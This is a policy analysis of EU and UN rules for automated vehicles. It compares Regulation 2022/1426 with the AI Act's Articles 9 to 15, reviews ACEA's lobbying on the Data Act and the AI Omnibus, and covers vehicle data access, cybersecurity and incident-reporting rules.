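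The new rules resemble the EU regulation but rely less on fixed tests. In UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This suits software that has to handle more situations than anyone can test, but it makes safety depend more on the skill of each country's assessors. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

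Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In July, Connected Automated Driving expected it to take effect about a month later, but GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, gave the date as January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is more plausible, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments only on 30 July, and the 1958 agreement gives them six months to object. The regulation is unlikely to end the EU's 1,500 limit by itself, since that limit is part of the EU's own rules for approving whole vehicles.

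### The argument over AI at GRVA

Before these rules existed, GRVA debated whether AI in vehicles needed its own rules. In May 2023, the industry groups CLEPA and OICA argued that existing UN regulations were still effective for AI. National experts were less confident. The British expert said systems that use machine learning were difficult to test and wanted regulators to consider AI's specific challenges. Japan's expert worried about how the technology might behave after deployment. The Commission's expert found the technology's "expandability" (probably an error in the minutes for "explainability") difficult to evaluate and thought monitoring on the road could help.

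The industry's proposals addressed some of these concerns. The French expert welcomed the principle that manufacturers should validate software and then freeze it, so that it does not keep learning in customers' cars. Canada's expert still preferred technology-neutral requirements. But freezing a model does not show that its training was sound, and OICA's own expert described "poisoned data" as a major issue. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the existing rules were enough, because corrupted training data can produce a model that passes its tests and later fails in a rare situation.

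OICA returned later that week with a draft resolution with guidelines on AI. The British expert said provisions on training data were needed, and the German expert asked whether recommendations alone would be too weak. GRVA scheduled the text for September 2023. CLEPA and OICA's *Initial points and terms to support discussions around the use of AI* (2023) lists it as a proposal for guidance on AI in road vehicles. No adopted version has been found.

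OICA, a federation whose members include national associations such as VDA, represents the car industry in Geneva. OICA and ACEA represent many of the same manufacturers, but the GRVA minutes name only OICA. Its positions are good evidence of what carmakers wanted, but not of what ACEA contributed.

### What ACEA asked for and what it got

ACEA had wanted rules for automated driving for years. *EU auto makers publish automated driving checklist* (Heeps, 2019) reported on a list of the regulations ACEA considered necessary. In September 2024, ACEA published recommendations in six areas, according to MarkLines' *ACEA releases recommendations for vehicle automation*. Girling's *ACEA's roadmap for AVs emphasises global harmonisation* reported that ACEA considered valet parking and automated yard logistics already commercially viable. ACEA expected goods and passenger services on public roads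 to take off from 2025 or 2026, and private cars to drive themselves on highways from 2027.

Some of what this plan called for has happened. WP.29 adopted global rules, and the Commission opened valet parking to large series first. But the Commission had presented its parking-first plan in June 2024, three months before the recommendations appeared, so the recommendations cannot be the source of that plan. UNECE recorded that, at WP.29 in March 2026, OICA expressed satisfaction with the draft global rules and called for further harmonisation on the use of ADS technology.

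ACEA's next opportunity came in December 2025, when the Commission sent Parliament and the Council of the European Union the Automotive Omnibus, a proposal to simplify vehicle law. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission cites ACEA's list of about 130 forthcoming laws affecting the industry, including the AI Act. Nearly 70 entries are updates to UN regulations, and the Commission identified about 40 that it will postpone or not adopt in the EU.

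ACEA's *Automotive Omnibus Proposed Amendments* (2026) mostly concern exhaust and brake emissions, but also cover small vehicles and charging. None deals specifically with automated driving. ACEA also repeated three requests from December 2024 about how the EU should make vehicle law.

| ACEA's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Global harmonisation of automated driving rules | WP.29 adopted global rules in June 2026 |
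| Group new vehicle rules into batches | The Commission accepted this as a principle, without proposing a legal duty |
| Apply new rules only to new vehicle types | The Commission wants to decide case by case |
| Create a Commission task force to check new laws | Not among the principles the Commission set out |
| Freeze requirements for small electric cars by law until 2036 | The Commission promised only to "endeavour" to freeze them for ten years |

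The freeze could matter for AI, although ACEA justified it by the cost of small cars. Under ACEA's wording, electric cars up to 4.2 metres long would have to meet only the type-approval requirements that applied at the end of 2025. If the Commission later wrote the AI Act's requirements into type approval, they would probably not bind these cars until 2036. The Omnibus was still under negotiation in August 2026, when the European Transport Safety Council criticised other amendments to it in *Automotive Omnibus* (2026).

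### Comparison with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

For driverless vehicles, the 2022 regulation already contains much of what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

| AI Act requirement | Counterpart in Regulation 2022/1426 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Hazard analysis and an audited safety management system | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10, data | Quality checks on data used for simulations | Quality and bias of training data |
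| Article 11, documentation | A documentation package, kept for ten years after production ends | Details of how the manufacturer trained a model |
| Article 12, logging | Records of 17 kinds of event, with time, place and software version | Little |
| Article 13, transparency | An operating manual for owners, operators, occupants and authorities | Accuracy figures and performance for particular groups |
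| Article 14, human oversight | A way for occupants to request a stop, and an operator if the safety case relies on one | A duty to have a person supervise the system |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance limits, fault tests and UN cybersecurity rules | Specific protection against poisoned training data |

The vehicle rules are in some ways stricter than the Act on risk management, documentation and accuracy, because an outside authority checks the manufacturer's work and many limits are numerical. They also require incident reporting and a safety management system, which Articles 9 to 15 do not. The carve-out therefore leaves a smaller gap for a driverless truck than the wording of the AI Act suggests.

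The largest omission concerns data. The European Commission sets no standard for the data used to train a model before sale, the subject the British expert raised in 2023. The manufacturer must document the data behind its simulations, including sensor bias, but "bias" here means measurement error rather than unequal treatment of people. If the system keeps learning, the manufacturer must also document its data processing.

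The regulation names wheelchair users among the road users that an ADS must detect, which partly addresses the worry about biased pedestrian detection. However, the minimum collision tests specify only pedestrians, cyclists, cars and motorcycles. An authority can add a wheelchair test but does not have to. The regulation also forbids an ADS from weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable. That rule applies to deliberate choices in an emergency, so it would not cover a system that detects some people less reliably.

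The automated driving rules handle human oversight differently from Article 14 of the AI Act. A remote operator can ask the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while it stands still, but may not drive it, and a manufacturer can design a vehicle without a remote operator. This avoids the problem of real-time supervision that Lölfing raised and relies on testing and monitoring instead.

The type-approval regulation and the General Safety Regulation mention the AI Act only in the duties that the Act itself added to them. The 2022 regulation predates the Act, and the recitals and articles of the March 2026 amendment do not mention the Act. The Commission breached no duty by leaving it out, because those duties did not yet apply. Their first test will be the next set of ADS rules that the Commission adopts under Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation. There may be less opportunity to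 build the Act into UN regulations, because WP.29 is not bound by EU law and most of its members have no reason to do so.

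## ACEA on data, cybersecurity and changes to the AI Act

During the AI Act negotiations, ACEA wrote in far more detail about another digital law, the Data Act. The Commission proposed it in February 2022 to give people and companies a right to the data their connected products generate. Carmakers had a lot at stake because this data can train driving software, predict breakdowns and support services that compete with their own.

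### What ACEA wanted from the Data Act

*Proposal for a Data Act*, ACEA's position paper of May 2022, supported fair access to data but called some of the provisions "simply unworkable". Its main technical argument was that only a fraction of a car's data reaches the manufacturer, because components exchange signals to keep the vehicle running and delete nearly all of them. Sending all the data over mobile networks could mean several dozen gigabytes per vehicle per day. ACEA therefore wanted the duty to share data to cover only "accessible data", which the manufacturer can obtain through an existing interface.

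The final Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, similarly gives users a right only to "readily available" data, meaning data that the company holding it can obtain without disproportionate effort. ACEA got less than it asked for on most other points.

ACEA wanted the owner of a trade secret to decide alone whether disclosure was necessary and which safeguards to apply. Under the final Data Act, a manufacturer can demand confidentiality measures and stop sharing data if the user ignores them. It can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely, and the user can challenge the refusal. ACEA also wanted to stop recipients from using the data to build competing services as well as competing products. Legislators banned only competing products, and the law firm Bird & Bird notes that the Data Act explicitly provides for sharing data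 with competing aftermarket services. Legislators also rejected ACEA's request that companies pay for data from the vehicles they use commercially.

ACEA asked for 36 months between the Data Act's entry into force and its application, where the Commission had proposed 12. The Act entered into force in January 2024 and has applied since 12 September 2025, 20 months later. The duty to design products for easy access to data, which ACEA considered the hardest part, began a year after that and covers only products new to the market. Carmakers therefore had 32 months to prepare for it.

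Volvo Cars, an ACEA member, also sent ACEA's proposed amendments to the Swedish government, which had a vote in the Council. The list of amendments was attached to Volvo's submission and had the same title as the paper, *Proposal for a Data Act*.

### The dispute over a separate law for vehicle data

Independent repairers, insurers and motoring clubs want an additional law specific to vehicles. The Data Act gives them access to data, with the user's consent, but not to the vehicle's functions. A repairer who can read a fault code may still need to send a command to test the part. An insurer that bases premiums on driving style needs comparable data from every make, and a motoring club offering remote breakdown help may need to contact the driver through the dashboard screen. The carmaker controls this access and may sell a competing service. The motoring federation FIA has estimated that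 weak competition could cost European consumers up to €32 billion.

The parts makers' association, CLEPA, also asks for a law covering "data, functions, and resources" in its *Joint call for regulatory action on access to in-vehicle data*. The tyre makers' association, ETRMA, makes a similar case in *Connected Roads* (2025), which also criticises the Data Act for unclear coverage and a lack of mandatory standards.

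ACEA's case is partly about safety. In its 2022 paper, ACEA warned that intruders could program extra keys or rewrite a control unit remotely, and that badly timed access could interfere with brakes or steering. These dangers are real, but they justify strict authentication more than they justify letting the manufacturer decide who gets access. A law could require both access and authentication. ACEA also asked the EU, in *Connected vehicle data sharing* (May 2025), to evaluate the Data Act's effects on the market before introducing new requirements.

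In 2022 ACEA attacked much of the Data Act, but three years later it was using the Act as an argument against further regulation. It wanted data to be covered by this general law rather than a vehicle-specific one, although for AI it had preferred vehicle law to a general law. ACEA could answer that it opposed a second layer of rules in both cases, but each time it also preferred the option that was less demanding for manufacturers.

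The European Commission issued guidance on vehicle data on the day the Data Act began to apply, in which it states that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The industry had also written its own guide, which ACEA and CLEPA both worked on, according to European Rubber Journal's *ETRMA joins automotive sector in drafting EU Data Act guide*. The two groups agreed on how to read the Act but not on whether it was sufficient. In *Automotive suppliers warn against weakening the EU Data Act* (2025), the suppliers' group CLEPA feared that the Commission's planned simplification of digital law would dilute the Act.

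In July 2026, bus operators, cities and hauliers reported problems with access to vehicle data. According to UITP's *Vehicle Operational Data Access in Public Transport* (2026), a joint statement, some manufacturers relabel sensor readings such as battery charge as "derived data" to take them outside the Act. Others offer data only through their own paid cloud platforms. UITP says operators have spent millions of euros on extra sensors to reconstruct data their vehicles already collect. UITP has an interest in the outcome and does not name the manufacturers or say how many there are. But the complaint concerns the same limit ACEA had sought between data manufacturers must share and data they need not.

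### Data for AI

In the May 2025 paper, ACEA also called for an industry-led framework for making data available for AI. MarkLines' *ACEA pushes for AI based vehicle data framework* reports that ACEA wanted this to include stronger cooperation and standardisation. Two months later, ACEA signed an agreement on cooperation and standardisation with an industry alliance for connected vehicles. COVESA (2025) describes a plan for a standard on-board interface for managing fleets of trucks and buses.

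Such an interface could solve the problem that different makes in a mixed fleet report the same measurement differently, but it would not settle who may use the data or at what price. Software that predicts failures also has to learn from long records of how parts wore out. UITP wants a right to those records, which manufacturers already use for their own services. In an industry-led framework, the companies that hold the records would have a large say in whether anyone else could train AI on them.

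ACEA also wanted looser data protection rules for its members' development work. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a March paper marked "internal" but available in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes limiting the special protection of sensitive data mainly to processing directly intended to reveal traits such as health or ethnic origin. Companies could also read data from a vehicle without consent for purposes with a potential "societal benefit". ACEA's list of these purposes includes the "improvement of connected vehicles", which could cover most product development.

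### Cybersecurity rules for vehicles

Two UN regulations form part of EU type approval. Under Regulation 155, an authority or its technical service first audits how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, including risks from suppliers' parts, and test its defences. After the vehicles are sold, it must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year.

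Regulation 156 covers software updates, including those that install a retrained AI driving model. The manufacturer must have a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority has approved, and must go back to the authority if it does. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, from toys to industrial software. It does not apply to products covered by the General Safety Regulation, so their manufacturers deal with vehicle authorities and avoid a second assessment, as they do under the AI Act's exemption for vehicles.

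The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars and trucks more completely than the AI Act does. The AI Act requires the Commission to take its requirements into account in future vehicle rules, while the Cyber Resilience Act creates no similar duty for cars and trucks. The cybersecurity exclusion is also easier to defend, because Regulation 155 was already in force when legislators adopted the exclusion, so they could compare the two sets of requirements. When they excluded vehicles from most of the AI Act, vehicle law had no general rules on training data or bias to compare with the Act's requirements.

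The AI Omnibus adds Article 42(3) to the AI Act, under which high-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Vehicle makers cannot use this provision and do not currently need it. If the Commission writes the AI Act's requirements into vehicle law, it could let compliance with Regulation 155 count in the same way.

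### Reporting incidents

After a single attack on connected trucks, a manufacturer might have to notify a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and the approval authority. VDA's *For a strong data and industrial base* (2026) complains that companies must report the same incident several times, and asks for harmonised reporting across the EU. The complaint is reasonable, because duplicate reporting takes up time that staff could spend stopping the attack.

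ACEA's known request from March 2026 is narrower and harder to justify. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to document every personal data breach. ACEA wants them to document only breaches likely to put people at high risk. The Commission had already proposed that companies notify authorities only of such breaches. If legislators accepted both changes, a company that wrongly judged a breach to be minor would not report it, and would not have to keep a record that an authority could use to discover the mistake.

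### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes its aims as solving implementation problems and reducing the regulatory burden. The other proposal in the same package, on data and cybersecurity, was still before Parliament in July 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The AI proposal moved faster because it had a deadline. The high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The Commission wanted the rules to apply once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates after which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council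 on 29 June. The European Union published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I, a delay of one year. These were the last possible dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies got certainty and the longest delay it allowed.

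### ACEA's requests and the final text

ACEA set out its own requests on the AI Act in February 2026.

| ACEA's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear application dates | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Met |
| Biometric definitions aligned with data protection law | Definitions unchanged | Not met |
| A risk-based approach to emotion recognition | Still high-risk under Annex III, and still banned at work with narrow exceptions | Not met |
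| No early sector-specific rules before standards exist | No deadline for vehicle rules, but no promise to wait for standards | Partly met |
| Relief for open-source AI | Repeats an exemption for open-source components that the 2024 Act already contained | Not met |
| Relief for companies within one group | A single supervisor for some AI that a group develops itself, but no lighter duties | Partly met |

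Using the GDPR's definition of biometric data, as ACEA requested, could have taken many in-cab cameras out of the AI Act's high-risk class for emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. Under the GDPR, data about a person's body or behaviour is biometric only if it allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition. A camera that reads a driver's expression without identifying the driver therefore processes biometric data under the AI Act, but probably not under the GDPR.

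The changes benefit corporate groups only modestly. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model if companies in the same group developed both the system and the model. This rule excludes AI related to Annex I products, so it would not cover driving software. It also helps only groups that build their own general-purpose models.

ACEA also signed two joint letters. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), dated 12 March, had nearly fifty signatories, including makers of machinery and medical devices. The signatories asked legislators to move product sectors from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where vehicles already were, and to adopt the postponement separately and quickly. Legislators moved only machinery and kept the postponement in the same law as the other changes. The letter lists the car industry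 among those facing problems with the AI Act, but its examples of double regulation are machinery, medical technology and radio equipment.

BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed on 10 April. Most of the 15 signatories represent internet, software or advertising companies. They welcomed the fixed dates, which both Parliament and the Council had by then accepted, and supported the move to Section B. Their other requests mostly failed:

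- They wanted 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six, and the final law gave four.
- They wanted the grace period to include systems launched after 2 August 2026 and the separate duty to label deepfakes. It includes neither.
- They wanted to end the registration of systems that fall under Annex III but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Legislators kept registration and shortened the form.

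### Why carmakers cared

In June 2026, Taylor Wessing expected the Omnibus to have little immediate effect on vehicle products, because of the existing carve-out. Carmakers still had several reasons to lobby.

The carve-out does not cover carmakers' recruitment tools or voice assistants, which helps explain ACEA's interest in the application dates and in the rules on marking synthetic audio. Several carmakers also own banks that lend to car buyers, and AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III. Carmakers benefit directly from the delay to December 2027 for recruitment and credit systems.

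Another reason is that cars contain radio equipment, which has its own product law in Section A. AI in a radio unit might therefore have come under the high-risk rules even though the car itself did not. The Omnibus makes this less likely by adding Article 6(1c), which disregards outside assessments that a product needs solely because of risks such as radio interference, if those risks do not affect health or safety.

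Carmakers also had to consider later vehicle rules, because a narrower definition or lighter requirement in the AI Act could eventually lighten those rules too.

### Rules in vehicle law, but not yet

ACEA's request for no early sector-specific rules is hard to reconcile with the sectoral approach it had wanted since 2020. Once legislators had largely agreed to that approach, ACEA asked that vehicle law not cover the subject in detail yet.

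There is a reasonable case for waiting. If the Commission wrote rules on training data for cars in 2027 and the general AI standards then took a different approach, manufacturers might have to redesign newly approved systems. A vehicle model takes years to develop, and suppliers sell the same components to several industries. Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the standards were late, and it would be odd to hold carmakers to an earlier date than everyone else. The Omnibus also instructs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together.

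ACEA's request has no end date. The rules for other companies will start in December 2027 or August 2028 even if the standards are still missing. Carmakers, however, would wait for standards that nobody can guarantee will be finished, and then for the Commission to write the vehicle rules. The Commission does not need the AI Act's standards to write those rules. It wrote detailed requirements for driverless vehicles in 2022, before the AI Act existed. It could start with the missing requirements on training data and refine them later.

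If vehicle law never adopts the AI Act's requirements, an arrangement meant to avoid duplicate rules will leave some risks unregulated. To be consistent, ACEA would have to accept a deadline for adopting them, like the one legislators set for machinery, and argue about their content.

### The case against the postponement

Consumer groups opposed reopening the Act. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that it would create legal uncertainty, expose consumers to unnecessary risks and undermine the work of responsible businesses that had prepared to comply. The last point deserves more attention than it received in the industry letters, because a supplier that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 lost its advantage over one that had waited. The EU's data protection authorities were less opposed to the proposal but wanted any delay kept to a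 minimum, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*.

The industry's strongest reply is that companies cannot sensibly prepare for requirements that lack standards, or for assessments by authorities that some countries have not yet set up. The EU gave both reasons in the Omnibus. The industry's cost figures are less persuasive when applied to carmakers. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of up to €319,000 in initial costs for a high-risk system is for small and medium-sized companies, and ACEA's members are among Europe's largest.

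For some systems the effect will last much longer than 16 months. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030. If one unit is sold before the rules start, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A supplier could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to truck makers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stayed the same. Frequent software updates will limit this, but the Act is not entirely clear about which changes are significant.
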